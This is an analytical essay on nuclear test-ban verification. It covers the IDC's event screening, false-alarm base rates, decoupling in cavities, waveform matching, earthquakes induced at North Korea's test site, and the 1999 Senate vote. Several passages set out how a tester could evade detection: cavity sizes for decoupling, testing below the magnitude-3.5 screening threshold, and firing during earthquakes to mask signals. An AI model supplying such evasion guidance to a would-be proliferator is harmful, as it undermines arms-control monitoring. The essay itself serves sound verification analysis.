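| Valid events lost | False events removed | Valid share afterwards | Extra false events removed per extra valid event lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 56% | 63 |
| 2.5% | 59% | 63% | 13 |
| 5% | 72% | 71% | 7 |
| 10% | 82% | 78% | 3 |

The filter can remove the first false events while losing few real ones, but the losses rise steeply as it removes more. At the 5% setting, it would discard nearly 1,300 real events a year. If it discarded real events at random, a secret test would have a 5% chance of being lost. The chance is probably higher for a small test, since weak events that few stations record look most like false ones.

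A state that knew the filter's rules could also try to exploit them. Cohen and colleagues therefore did not give their filters an event's location, because testers might learn where the software was quick to dismiss events. The random forests still receive some location information, because the list of stations that detected an event shows roughly where it was. The companion paper suggests using the score to support analysts. If the score were used only to set the order in which they reviewed candidates, false events would still take up some of their time, but the filter would not delete any real ones.

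## Sorting real events into natural and suspicious

Event screening begins after the analysts finish the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The IDC's software applies a few physical tests to each event and issues a shorter list that leaves out the events that appear natural or non-nuclear.

The working assumption is that an event could be an explosion until the data show otherwise with high confidence. This is the null hypothesis, and the software rejects it and removes the event only when an explosion would have been very unlikely to produce the measurements. Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011) justify this caution in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms* on the grounds that dismissing a real nuclear explosion could have serious political consequences and might even lead to deaths. If an earthquake stays on the list, someone only has to examine it more closely.

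### Depth and ocean sound

Nobody can bury a nuclear device ten kilometres down, so any source known to be deeper than that is natural. But depth is hard to establish, because at distant stations the signal from a deep event looks much like the signal from a shallow one that happened slightly earlier. Bowers and Selby (2009) write in *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that even with closer stations, depth estimates are usually unreliable for anything shallower than 50 km.

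The rule therefore requires 97.5% confidence that the source was deeper than 10 km, and adds a fixed margin, for example 20 km, for errors in the model of the Earth. With that margin and a standard error of 5 km, the software screens out an event only if its estimated depth is at least about 40 km. When Bowers and Selby wrote, the depth test removed about 15% of reviewed events.

A better measure of depth is the echo from a wave that travels up from the source and bounces off the surface. The echo arrives later when the source is deeper. But seismologists have found these echoes harder to identify routinely than they expected.

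For events at sea, the software uses underwater sound. Hydroacoustic stations can detect an explosion in deep water from across an ocean. The software screens out an event if it certainly happened offshore, in deep enough water, and a station with a clear path to it recorded nothing like an explosion. The path must be clear because an island could block the sound. This method assumes that anyone testing a device at sea would set it off in the water rather than in a shaft under the seabed.

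### Surface waves against body waves

The third test, Ms:mb, compares an event's surface-wave magnitude (Ms) with its body-wave magnitude (mb). Ms is based on surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds, and mb on P waves (the compressional waves that arrive first) with a period of about one second. Seismologists noticed in the 1960s that earthquakes usually have a larger Ms than explosions with the same mb. An explosion pushes the rock outward in all directions almost at once, which makes a sharp P wave. In an earthquake, two sides of a fault slide past each other, and more of the energy goes into shearing the rock and into slow waves along the surface.

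Deep earthquakes look like explosions on this test because they make weak surface waves, though the depth test may identify them as earthquakes. Some shallow earthquakes also look like explosions.

Small events are the main problem. Woods, Kedar and Helmberger (1993), in *ML:Mo as a Regional Seismic Discriminant*, noted that the method stops working when distant stations can no longer detect the surface waves. Bowers and Selby say this happens for explosions below a body-wave magnitude of around 4.5, unless there are stations within about 2,000 km. They also say that explosions and earthquakes may become harder to tell apart below that size even when the waves are measurable.

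The surface waves recorded after an event can also come from a different event. When Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon on 30 May 1998, surface waves from an earthquake in Afghanistan half an hour earlier hid those from the test. The IDC's software assigns surface waves to events automatically, and *Towards Assessing the Quality of Surface Waves in the Reviewed Event Bulletin* (Condon, Keeble and Selby, 2022) identifies several situations in which it can assign them to the wrong event.

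To turn the comparison into a hypothesis test, one needs to know how much the difference between the two magnitudes varies among explosions. Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, write the measurement at station i as

Msᵢ − mb = μ + E + εᵢ

Here μ is the average difference for explosions. E is the model error, which varies from event to event but is the same for every station that records the event. It comes from things like the local rock, the exact depth and imperfect corrections for the path of the waves. The last term, εᵢ, is noise at the individual station. If the variance of the model error is τ² and that of the station noise is σ², the test statistic for an average over n stations is

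Z = ((Ms − mb) − μ) ÷ √(τ² + σ²/n)

More stations reduce the noise term, σ²/n, but not τ². Anderson and Selby's calibrated values are −1.4 for μ, 0.15 for τ² and 0.1 for σ². If 20 stations record an earthquake with both magnitudes equal to 5, Z is 1.4 ÷ 0.394, or about 3.6. An explosion would give a value that high only about once in 5,000 times, so the test rejects the explosion hypothesis and screens out the earthquake.

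### How North Korea's tests strained the rule

The IDC's original rule used a line on a graph of the two magnitudes:

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.20

An event counted as natural if its surface-wave magnitude was above the line by more than an allowance for measurement error. The line was based on older explosions, and North Korea's tests did not fit it well. Selby (2015) noted in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* that the country's first three tests all had stronger surface waves than other explosions of similar body-wave magnitude.

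In response, Selby, Marshall and Bowers (2012), in *mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited*, changed the slope of the line to 1:

Ms = mb − 0.64

The constant agrees with Anderson and Selby's numbers. If the test is allowed to dismiss 2.5% of explosions and there are many stations, the limit for Ms − mb is −1.4 + 1.96 × √0.15 = −0.64.

The table applies both lines to the IDC's magnitudes for the six tests, which Kitov and Rozhkov (2017) list in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*. The IDC has no surface-wave magnitude for the 2006 test.

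| Test | mb | Ms | Old line at this mb | Revised line at this mb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.08 | none | 2.90 | 3.44 |
| May 2009 | 4.51 | 3.56 | 3.44 | 3.87 |
| February 2013 | 4.92 | 3.95 | 3.95 | 4.28 |
| January 2016 | 4.82 | 3.92 | 3.83 | 4.18 |
| September 2016 | 5.09 | 4.17 | 4.16 | 4.45 |
| September 2017 | 6.07 | 4.91 | 5.39 | 5.43 |

Three of the five measured tests are just on the earthquake side of the old line, and the 2013 test is exactly on it. All five are on the explosion side of the revised line, by at least a quarter of a magnitude unit.

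The allowance for error was also too small, so changing the slope was not enough. Anderson and Selby show this with the 2009 nuclear test, using slightly different magnitudes of 4.62 for mb and 3.687 for Ms, averaged over 27 stations. Ms − mb is then −0.933, or 0.467 above the explosion average. The commonly used formula left out the model error and divided 0.467 by √(0.1/27), or 0.061. With the resulting Z of 7.7, a real nuclear explosion is dismissed with near certainty. With the model error included, the divisor is 0.392 and Z is 1.2. About 12% of explosions would score at least that high, so the event stays on the list.

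The old formula treated the measurements from 27 stations as independent evidence. Their noise was independent, but they all measured the same unusual explosion. Multiplying the error rates of stations that tend to err together is the same mistake. Here it would have led to a missed violation instead of a false alarm.

The revised rule keeps some small earthquakes on the list that the old rule would have removed. The two lines cross at a body-wave magnitude of about 6.2, and below that the revised line is higher. At magnitude 4 the gap is 0.56, so an earthquake's surface waves have to be about 3.6 times as large as before for it to be screened out.

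Another new test site could also cause problems for the revised rule, because the rule is still calibrated on past explosions. Anderson and colleagues calibrated their version of the test on 59 Soviet, Chinese and French explosions and 129 earthquakes and mining events. An earlier evaluation, *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* (2000), used 93 historical explosions from just two sites, Nevada and Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Bowers and Selby warn that such explosions are not a random sample of what a tester might do under the treaty. Unlike most of the people who set off those explosions, a treaty violator would care whether anyone detected the seismic waves.

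There is also no complete physical theory to fill the gap. India's test of May 1998 produced surface waves with the opposite polarity to those expected from a simple explosion, probably because the blast released stress already in the rock. In 2015, Selby wrote that the physical basis of the screening test was still not fully understood, and the IDC's screening criteria were still officially "experimental" and "provisional".

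### Twenty-five years of screening

Each test gives the event a score, and a positive score means the event looks natural. The software then puts the event in one of four categories. Villagrán and colleagues expect the shares below, based on the years 2012 to 2024. The yearly counts are those shares multiplied by the average of about 36,100 reviewed events a year in that period.

| Category | What puts an event there | Share | Events a year |
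|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out | At least one test has a positive score | 32% | 11,600 |
| Not considered | Body-wave magnitude below 3.5 | 35% | 12,600 |
| Insufficient data | No test could be computed | 19% | 6,900 |
| Not screened out | At least one test computed, none positive | 14% | 5,100 |

Therefore, 54% of all reviewed events never get a usable test result. The IDC's screened bulletin leaves out only the first category, so it contains 68% of the events. The tests remove about half of the events large enough to be considered.

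Screening works much better for large events. Just above magnitude 3.5, it screens out about 45% of events. Another 38% lack the data needed for testing, and the remaining 17% or so are tested but not screened out. Between 4 and 4.5, the share without data drops to about 20%, while the share tested but not screened out rises to about 20%. Above magnitude 6, about 95% are screened out. Large earthquakes are easy to screen out because many stations record their surface waves clearly. A state that wanted to hide a test would choose a small one, in the range where screening is weakest.

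By the usual rule of thumb, the magnitude 3.5 cut-off corresponds to an explosion in hard rock with a yield of about 50 to 220 tonnes. A smaller explosion would fall in the "not considered" category even if the IDC detected and located it accurately.

Governments don't seem to rely much on screening. Villagrán and colleagues counted 117 subscriptions to the Reviewed Event Bulletin but only 15 to the screened version. They also point out that the IDC's training courses for national data centres include no lectures or exercises on screening, which they consider very important for verification.

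### Why "not screened out" is not an accusation

The IDC's software categorised 791,820 events between March 2001 and the end of 2024. North Korea's six tests, the only ones any country announced in that time, make up about one in 132,000 of them.

A nuclear test should end up in the category "not screened out", but nearly all the other events there have innocent causes. The yearly figures add up to roughly 92,000 events in this category over the whole period. If all six North Korean tests were among them, about one event in 15,000 would be a North Korean test.

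The label is weak evidence of a nuclear test, even if every test gets it. Ordinary reviewed events get it 14% of the time, so the likelihood ratio cannot be more than about 7. If one event in 36,000 is a test, the label raises the odds to about 1 in 5,000 at best. An event gets the label when the software does not find enough evidence to dismiss it, often because the depth estimate was poor or the surface waves were weak.

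The number of such events also changes for reasons unrelated to nuclear testing. Their share of reviewed events rose from 3.9% (about 1,400 events) in 2009 to 10.0% (about 3,800) in 2010, even though North Korea announced one test in 2009 and none in 2010.

Pearce reports in *North Korea* that the bulletin for 9 October 2006, the day of the first North Korean test, contained over 100 events. Screening removed all but ten, one of which was the test. North Korea had announced it, so governments knew which event to look at without the software. Without an announcement, they would have had to compare the ten events by location and more detailed analysis. Ten is a manageable number, and it was about what one would expect on any day that year.

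The IDC is just as cautious about clear cases. More than 100 stations contributed to the analysis of the much larger 2017 explosion at the same site. The CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) called it "consistent with a man-made explosion" and withheld the word "nuclear" pending further evidence.

### The P/S ratio and the reversed "false positive"

The software also computes a fourth score, which the IDC does not use. This score compares the P wave with the S wave, the shear wave that arrives later. Explosions make strong P waves and comparatively weak S waves. The CTBTO (2007) published an example from its station at Wonju in South Korea, which recorded both the 2006 test and a shallow earthquake of similar size within 80 km of the test. The test's record starts with a large, abrupt P wave and contains little shear energy compared with the earthquake's.

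The ratio is attractive for small events because it needs no surface waves. The IDC's version uses vibrations of 6 to 8 cycles per second at distances of roughly 300 to 1,900 km. Kitov and Rozhkov tried a similar method on North Korea's six explosions and six small aftershocks. At the South Korean array, they estimated a probability of over 99.996% that any given aftershock did not belong with the explosions. But they warn that this result applies only to aftershocks of the tests and may not hold for ordinary earthquakes in the area.

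The ratio is harder to apply worldwide. Rock between the source and the station weakens P and S waves by different amounts, which vary by region. Bowers and Selby cite a case in which P waves from the same sources differed by a factor of 20 within one network in Kyrgyzstan. The IDC's software corrects for this using past earthquakes in the region, or a global average where there are few of them. Automatic processing can also assign P and S waves incorrectly. This happened in one analysis of Pakistan's test of 28 May 1998, and the ratio then apparently failed to identify the explosion.

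The CTBTO's Working Group B, where member states discuss verification, decided at its 49th session not to use the score for screening. According to Villagrán and colleagues, this was because the score would make "false positives" more likely, and the software might then screen out a real explosion.

The IDC tests for signs that an event is natural, so a positive result means "natural", and a false positive is an explosion that the software wrongly classifies as natural. That is a missed violation, whereas "false positive" usually means a false alarm. Koermer and colleagues, whose classifier is designed to detect explosions, call the same mistake a false negative. A reader who compares "false positive rates" from the two sources without noticing this difference would mistake the safer system for the more dangerous one.

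The working group's worry also has a simple mathematical basis. One positive score is enough to screen an event out, so adding a test, however good, can never reduce the number of explosions dismissed, and any errors it makes can increase it. If each test wrongly dismisses 2.5% of explosions and the errors are independent, two tests together dismiss 4.9% and three dismiss 7.3%. The formula is the same as for repeated false accusations, 1 − (1 − q)^n, except that q is now the chance that a test wrongly dismisses an explosion.

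Without the ratio, more innocent events remain on the list. Some of the 6,900 events a year with insufficient data probably have usable P and S waves. Governments and independent seismologists can still compute the ratio themselves, as some did for the June 2020 event near Lop Nur.

### Combining the measurements

A different rule for combining tests could use more evidence without dismissing more explosions. Anderson and Selby suggest two standard methods. Both start from each test's p-value, the probability that an explosion would look at least as earthquake-like as the event did.

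Tippett's method still lets a single test dismiss an event but makes each test stricter. To hold the overall chance of dismissing an explosion at 2.5% with three tests, each test may dismiss only 0.84% of explosions. Fisher's method instead combines the p-values by multiplying the sum of their natural logarithms by −2 and comparing the result with a known distribution. If two independent tests each give a p-value of 5%, neither would dismiss the event at the 2.5% level, but their combined p-value of 1.7% would. Both methods require independent tests and accurate p-values.

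Bowers and Selby describe a more radical alternative, in which analysts assume that each event is an earthquake and look for the ones that don't fit. Seismologists know what earthquakes look like from vast numbers of recordings, but they have few explosions to learn from. Analysts could then study the misfits in regions that interest them. However, they would no longer presume that an event may be an explosion, so a test that resembled an earthquake would attract no attention.

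The Bayesian classifier by Koermer and colleagues picks the verdict with the smallest expected loss. It learns from past events in each category, using measurements such as depth, the two magnitudes and the direction in which the ground first moved. The earlier method it builds on needs the same complete set of measurements for every event, which is a serious limitation because small events often lack some of them. The new classifier fills each gap in its training data with many random values that are plausible given the other measurements, and averages over the results. For a new event with gaps, it uses whatever measurements are available.

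Koermer and colleagues tested it on artificial data with three categories of event, one representing explosions. Each training set had 25 complete records and 125 with half of the values missing. The test events were also missing half of their values. The table gives the share of explosions missed, followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Method | 4 measurements | 10 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, complete records only | 74% / 4% | 69% / 3% |
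| Bayesian method, all records | 45% / 8% | 15% / 4% |
| The same, with a missed explosion counted as twice as bad as a false alarm | 23% / 24% | 11% / 7% |

With ten measurements, the Bayesian method misses far fewer explosions with almost the same false-alarm rate. With four measurements, which is closer to what seismologists have for a small event, the choice is mostly about which error to accept. Counting each missed explosion as two errors halves the misses but triples the false alarms.

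These rates would not be good enough to find a secret test among ordinary events. The best likelihood ratio in the table is 0.85 ÷ 0.04, or about 21. If one event in 36,000 were a test, about one alarm in 1,700 would be an actual test.

Explosions also made up about a third of all events in the trial, and the classifier's prior probabilities came from that data. With a realistic prior, and a missed explosion counted as twice as bad as a false alarm, the classifier would call an event an explosion only if the evidence had a likelihood ratio of at least about 18,000, which would almost never happen. Users would have to give a missed explosion much more weight, or set a separate prior for each region, and then defend that choice to governments that disagree about both the weights and the priors.

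The classifier's handling of unfamiliar events could matter even more. After provisionally calling an event an explosion, it checks whether the event is typical of past explosions. The version with only two verdicts labels an event that fails this check "not an explosion", whereas the IDC's rule would keep the event on the list unless it looked natural. North Korea's tests had unusually strong surface waves for explosions, so a classifier trained only on older tests could have rejected them. The version with several categories is safer for such events because it labels them outliers and leaves them for further analysis.

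## Smaller and muffled explosions, and the innocent events that come with them

A state can try to hide a nuclear test by making it small or muffling it. Monitors can respond by looking for weaker signals, but the Earth produces far more weak signals than strong ones, so a lower detection limit also picks up many more innocent events that someone has to explain.

### How many earthquakes a lower limit adds

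Seismologists describe the relation between the size and number of earthquakes with the Gutenberg-Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − b·m

N is the number of earthquakes a year with magnitude m or larger. The constant a depends on how active the region is, and b on how fast N grows as m falls. *Spatiotemporal Analysis for Frequency–Magnitude Distribution of Earthquakes Across Mainland China* (Zhou, Zhang and Mousavi, 2026) gives a worldwide average of about 1 for b. Lowering the magnitude limit m by one unit multiplies N by 10^b, whatever the value of a. With b at 1, that means ten times as many earthquakes, and lowering the limit by half a unit means about three times as many.

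Around 1,500 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 5 worldwide, which puts the constant *a* at about 8.2. The law then gives 15,000 a year at magnitude 4 or above and 150,000 at magnitude 3 or above. At 3.5 or above it gives 47,000, twice the 23,500 or so that the Reviewed Event Bulletin lists at that size. The gap arises partly because the network misses some earthquakes and partly because the IDC tends to assign lower magnitudes than other agencies. The IDC gave North Korea's 2017 test a magnitude of 6.07, and the US Geological Survey gave it 6.3, according to Digi24's *Cel mai mare test nuclear al Coreei de Nord*, a Romanian news report.

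The tenfold rule may be wrong for a particular region. Zhou and colleagues found a b of only 0.76 along the Longmenshan mountains in Sichuan for 2006 to 2010, which includes the great Wenchuan earthquake. At that value, earthquakes become 5.8 times as numerous with each one-unit drop in magnitude. For the next six years, two methods gave 0.88 and 1.01 for the same region, or 7.6 and 10.2 times as many. Values were also below average in northwest China, where the Lop Nur test site is.

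Mine and quarry blasts add to the number of small innocent events. Mines usually set off rows of holes a fraction of a second apart rather than firing a large charge all at once. This breaks the rock better and weakens the seismic signal, so even blasts that use many tonnes of explosive tend to be small seismic events. These blasts are harder to tell apart from nuclear tests than earthquakes are, because they are also explosions. Seismologists can look for the pattern of the delays, or check whether the event happened at a known mine during working hours, but a tester could choose the same place and time.

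### How a cavity muffles an explosion

In a coupled nuclear explosion, the device goes off in close contact with rock. The shock melts and crushes the rock around it and stresses the rock farther out beyond its strength. Much of the resulting displacement is permanent, and it generates strong seismic waves. Setting off the device in a large chamber, called decoupling, spreads the energy through the air and over a much larger wall. If the pressure is low enough, the rock responds elastically, moving outward slightly and springing back.

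A rough calculation gives the size of chamber needed. Once the first shock has passed, the average gas pressure is

p = (γ − 1) × E ÷ V

where E is the energy of the explosion, V is the volume of the chamber and γ is a property of the gas, about 1.2 for very hot air. One kiloton is 4.2 × 10¹² joules. A spherical chamber with a radius of 25 metres has a volume of about 65,000 cubic metres, so the pressure is around 13 megapascals, or 130 atmospheres. A kilometre down, the weight of the salt above already presses on the rock with about 22 megapascals. The explosion therefore pushes on the wall less hard than the ground does, and most of the wall's movement is elastic. Because the pressure depends on E ÷ V, a ten-kiloton test needs ten times the volume, or a radius of about 54 metres.

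Such a chamber is easiest to make in salt. Engineers can dissolve the salt with water and pump out the brine, and thick salt deposits have few open cracks. In granite, digging a chamber of the same size would leave about 170,000 tonnes of broken rock, which might be visible to satellites. Hard rock also has natural cracks. Radioactive gas can leak out through them, and the rock can slip along them instead of springing back, which weakens the muffling.

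The main evidence for the effect comes from two American tests in a salt dome in Mississippi. In October 1964, Salmon exploded 5.3 kilotons in close contact with the salt, about 830 metres down, and left a cavity about 17 metres in radius. In December 1966, Sterling exploded 380 tonnes inside that cavity. Seismologists found that Sterling's signals were about 70 times weaker than they would have expected from a coupled explosion of the same yield in the same salt. Relative to its yield, the Sterling cavity was slightly smaller than the 25-metre chamber in the calculation.

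This factor of 70 is the largest on record, according to a 2012 National Academies of Sciences report on the test ban, summarised in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). For hard rock, the report gave a factor of only 20 to 40. It also described uncertainty about the actual amount of decoupling as a difficult technical challenge. A tester who expected a factor of 40 and got 10 would produce a signal four times as large as planned. Creating Sterling's cavity also took a coupled explosion of more than five kilotons, so it was not done secretly.

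An experiment in Nevada may provide more measurements. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel there, mainly to improve the detection of decoupled explosions. The United States accuses China of carrying out a decoupled test in 2020, which China calls "entirely unfounded", according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment*. NNSA (2026) lists accelerometers, seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors around the explosion, along with samplers for chemicals and for radioactive tracers released with it. The agency plans to use the data to check its models and refine its detection algorithms.

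NNSA did not give the size of the charge or any results when it announced the experiment. The experiment's usefulness will depend partly on how well its results apply to other rock. The tunnel runs through volcanic tuff, which is softer than granite, while Liang writes that China tested in granite and other rock types at Lop Nur. Chemical explosives also produce much more gas per unit of energy than a nuclear device does, so the pressure in a chamber rises and falls differently.

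### A one-kiloton test, coupled and decoupled

A common formula for explosions in hard rock is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

with the yield Y in kilotons. It fits the old Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. In places where the rock deep below absorbs more of the waves, as in Nevada, the constant is closer to 4.0.

The slope of 0.75 comes mostly from explosions larger than one kiloton. For smaller ones, theory suggests a slope closer to 1, because the long waves that distant stations record should grow in proportion to the energy. The table therefore gives results for both slopes. In it, a test decoupled by a factor of 20 counts as a coupled test with one twentieth of the yield, and the worldwide number of earthquakes comes from the Gutenberg-Richter law, assuming b = 1.

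| One-kiloton test | Looks like | Magnitude, slope 0.75 | Earthquakes a year at least that large | Magnitude, slope 1 | Earthquakes a year at least that large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 1,000 tonnes | 4.45 | 5,300 | 4.45 | 5,300 |
| Decoupled by 20 | 50 tonnes | 3.5 | 50,000 | 3.1 | 110,000 |
| Decoupled by 40 | 25 tonnes | 3.2 | 85,000 | 2.8 | 210,000 |
| Decoupled by 70 | 14 tonnes | 3.1 | 130,000 | 2.6 | 370,000 |

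The number of earthquakes grows by the decoupling factor raised to the power of the slope, so a factor of 70 brings in 70 times as many earthquakes with a slope of 1 and 24 times as many with a slope of 0.75. Using 4.0 as the constant instead of 4.45 would multiply every count by 2.8. The count for the most strongly muffled test could therefore range from 130,000 to about a million.

Applied to 5,300 earthquakes a year, the invented detector, with its 95% detection probability and 1% false-alarm rate, would raise about 53 false alarms. With one real test a year, about 1.8% of its alarms would be true. To detect the same test decoupled by a factor of 70, it would have to examine at least 130,000 earthquakes a year. It would then raise about 1,300 false alarms, and only 0.07% of its alarms would be true. Keeping the number of false alarms at 53 would require a false-alarm rate 24 times lower,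 even though fewer stations record these smaller events and their surface waves are weaker. Many of these earthquakes are deep or far from land, which makes them easier to rule out as tests, but the ratio between the rows would be about the same for shallow earthquakes on land.

All the decoupled tests in the table fall below magnitude 3.5, the smallest magnitude the IDC's screening software considers. According to Liang's summary of the National Academies report, tests of 100 tonnes to one kiloton could still help a state improve its implosion designs, and even smaller ones could be used for safety tests and simple low-yield weapons.

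Decoupling could in principle hide larger tests as well. If the network can identify coupled explosions down to 500 tonnes, decoupling by a factor of 20 raises that limit to 10 kilotons, and a factor of 70 raises it to 35 kilotons. Opponents of the treaty argued this way in the Senate in 1999. But a 35-kiloton test would need a chamber of more than two million cubic metres, over a hundred times the volume of the one used for Sterling.

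### Nearby stations and familiar waveforms

Stations close to a test site can detect explosions far below the worldwide limit of 500 tonnes because the waves have lost less energy on the way, particularly at high frequencies. High frequencies help detect decoupled explosions because a cavity muffles them much less than it muffles low frequencies. An array of sensors improves detection further. Software shifts the sensors' records so that a wave from a chosen direction lines up, then adds them. The signal grows in proportion to the number of sensors, while random noise grows only as the square root of that number, so 25 sensors improve the ratio of signal to noise about fivefold.

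Waveform matching can find still smaller events. Two sources close together send waves through almost the same rock to a given station, so their records look alike even if one source is much weaker. The software slides the record of a known event, called a template, along the new data and calculates at each moment

C = Σ xᵢyᵢ ÷ √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

where the x values are the template and the y values are the new record. C is 1 for a perfect match in shape, whatever the size, and averages 0 for unrelated noise. The method uses the whole shape of the signal, so it can find events too weak for an analyst to see. With templates from a known test site, the IMS may be able to detect new underground explosions there of a few tonnes or less, according to a 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that Liang cites.

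Lowering the threshold for C catches more real matches but also lets through more chance ones. Suppose a template contains 240 independent values, roughly what 30 seconds of record provides in a band four cycles per second wide. Random noise then typically produces values of C around 1 ÷ √240, or about 0.065. At one station, a threshold of 0.30 would let through about one chance match a day, and a threshold of 0.25 would let through more than 30. Requiring a second station to agree removes most of these, as long as the errors at the two stations are independent.

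The method's more basic limitation is that it finds only events close to a template. If a state tests at a new site, there is no template to match. Because the match depends mainly on the path of the waves, it is better evidence of where an event happened than of what caused it. A small earthquake beside an old test tunnel may match the template about as well as a small explosion would.

### Earthquakes that follow nuclear tests

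North Korea's test site used to be unusually easy to monitor. According to Kwang-Hee Kim of Pusan National University, major earthquake catalogues list no shallow earthquakes within 50 km of it from 1904 until the sixth test on 3 September 2017 (Starr, 2026, *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017*). Until then, any seismic event there large enough to appear in those catalogues was almost certainly a nuclear test.

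Kim, Xingli Fan and colleagues then used waveform matching to search 17 years of recordings from China and South Korea. In *Nuclear tests at Mt. Mantap have reactivated intraplate faults* (*Science*, 2026), they report 1,399 earthquakes near the site between 2008 and May 2025, of which they could locate 955 precisely. Most were below magnitude 2, and the largest reached 3.4. About 60 came before the sixth test and 1,330 after it, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults* (2026).

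Underground explosions often set off small earthquakes. Hamilton, McKeown and Healy (1969), in *Seismic activity and faulting associated with a large underground nuclear explosion*, found a series of them within 13 km of Benham, an American test of 1.1 megatons. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea’s nuclear test faults raise fresh concern over Mount Paektu* reports that such activity faded within days to weeks at Nevada and Semipalatinsk. In North Korea, the cavity apparently collapsed eight and a half minutes after the sixth test, causing an event of about magnitude 4.1, and there was little seismic activity for the next 20 days. Earthquakes then became more frequent and released more energy over the years, and this trend continued until the data ended. They lie along two zones about 24 km long. Fan and colleagues think that the repeated explosions damaged the shallow rock and shifted stress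 onto existing faults, which have been slipping ever since.

The tests have changed the site's base rate. Between the first test and the sixth, the site had six nuclear explosions and about 60 small earthquakes, so about one event in eleven was a test. Since then it has had about 170 earthquakes a year. If North Korea now carried out one small test a year, about one event in 170 would be a test. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 95 would have meant a 90% probability of a test under the old base rate, but means only about 35% under the new one.

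The IDC's usual tests would not help much. The Korea Times reports that most of the earthquakes were within a kilometre of the surface, so their depth does not rule out an explosion. Apart from the collapse, all the events were below the magnitude at which screening starts. Metcalfe (2026) reports in *North Korea's nuclear tests* that Fan and colleagues warn that earthquakes years after an explosion could make it harder to work out what caused a new event.

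Staff at the CTBTO had already faced this problem. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) reports that the IDC found more than 20 small events near the site between January and October 2021, and counts about 100 reliable detections in the whole sequence up to then. In *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*, Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov asked whether such events were aftershocks or hidden tests. They ran their aftershock templates over data going back to 2009 and found no good matches in the periods without aftershocks. They took this as evidence that the site has no natural earthquakes of its own, at least down to the size their method could detect. That makes the tests the likely cause of the later earthquakes, but it does not show that every event since then was an earthquake.

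Precise locations can help distinguish earthquakes from explosions. *Analyses of Small Seismic Events Around the Underground Nuclear Test Site* locates 78 of the larger events (magnitudes 2.5 to 3.4) to within about 200 metres horizontally, using stations 350 to 600 km away. Some of them lie along straight lines that may be unmapped faults. An event on one of these lines is more likely to be an earthquake, while one beneath a newly dug tunnel would deserve more attention. The ratio of P to S waves, which separated the six tests from six of their aftershocks, could then provide a check independent of location.

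### Explosions hidden behind earthquakes

Earthquakes can also hide an explosion. If waves from both reach a station at the same time, the earthquake's waves distort the explosion's signal, and a detector that looks for the shape of that signal may miss it.

Joshua Carmichael, who also worked on the Bayesian classifier, and colleagues at Los Alamos measured this effect in a 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Seismological Society of America*. Their detector found a buried 1.7-ton explosion about 97% of the time in ordinary noise. This fell to 37% when an earthquake occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 km of the explosion. Earthquakes can hide each other in the same way. In a swarm of similar earthquakes with overlapping signals, detection fell from 92% to 16%, so catalogues made by waveform matching probably leave out many small events when activity is highest.

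Masking also means a monitor learns less when the detector finds nothing. If the detector normally catches 97% of such explosions, finding nothing cuts the odds that one took place by a factor of about 33. During an earthquake it catches 37%, so finding nothing cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.6.

This is unlikely to happen by accident. Even with 170 earthquakes a year near North Korea's test site, the chance that one falls within 100 seconds of a randomly timed explosion is about 1 in 900, and most of these earthquakes are probably too weak to hide much. To use the effect deliberately, a tester would have to keep a device ready in its tunnel, perhaps for months, and fire it within a minute or two of a suitable earthquake. Aftershocks would shorten the wait, since a large earthquake may be followed by several chances in a day, when analysts already have far more events to review than usual.

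## The 1999 Senate dispute over what counts as good enough detection

Opponents of the CTBT emphasized decoupling when the United States Senate debated the treaty in October 1999. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority and got 48 votes, with 51 against. Both sides accepted that a careful cheat could hide some tests, but they disagreed about how large those tests could be and whether hiding them would benefit the cheat.

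### Thirteen days from announcement to vote

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, but the Republican leadership did not bring it to a vote for two years. On 30 September 1999 the majority leader, Trent Lott, suddenly scheduled one. Sykes (2000), a seismologist who supports the treaty, writes in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* that opponents had spent months secretly preparing briefing books, while supporters did little until after Lott's announcement.

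Three days later, the Washington Post reported that the CIA could not monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. The agency could not tell whether two events that September at Russia's test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya were nuclear explosions. According to the newspaper, congressional staff had heard this assessment before Lott scheduled the vote.

The hearings were short. The Intelligence Committee held one two-hour session and wrote no full report. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opened its "final hearing" on 7 October, and Senator Joseph Biden replied that it was also the first, according to the transcript in the committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000). Sykes counts only one witness who testified specifically about verification, the CIA's deputy director, and he spoke in closed session.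 Lott argued that 15 or 16 hours of floor debate was more than most treaties got. The Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, answered that a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had received 23 days of committee hearings, according to the Congressional Record (1999) for 13 October.

By then many supporters wanted to postpone a vote they expected to lose. Senator Arlen Specter, one of the few Republicans in favour, explained in the Congressional Record (1999) for 8 October why this failed. Lott would not postpone the vote if that meant facing demands for another throughout the 2000 election year, and Clinton would not promise to stay silent for that long.

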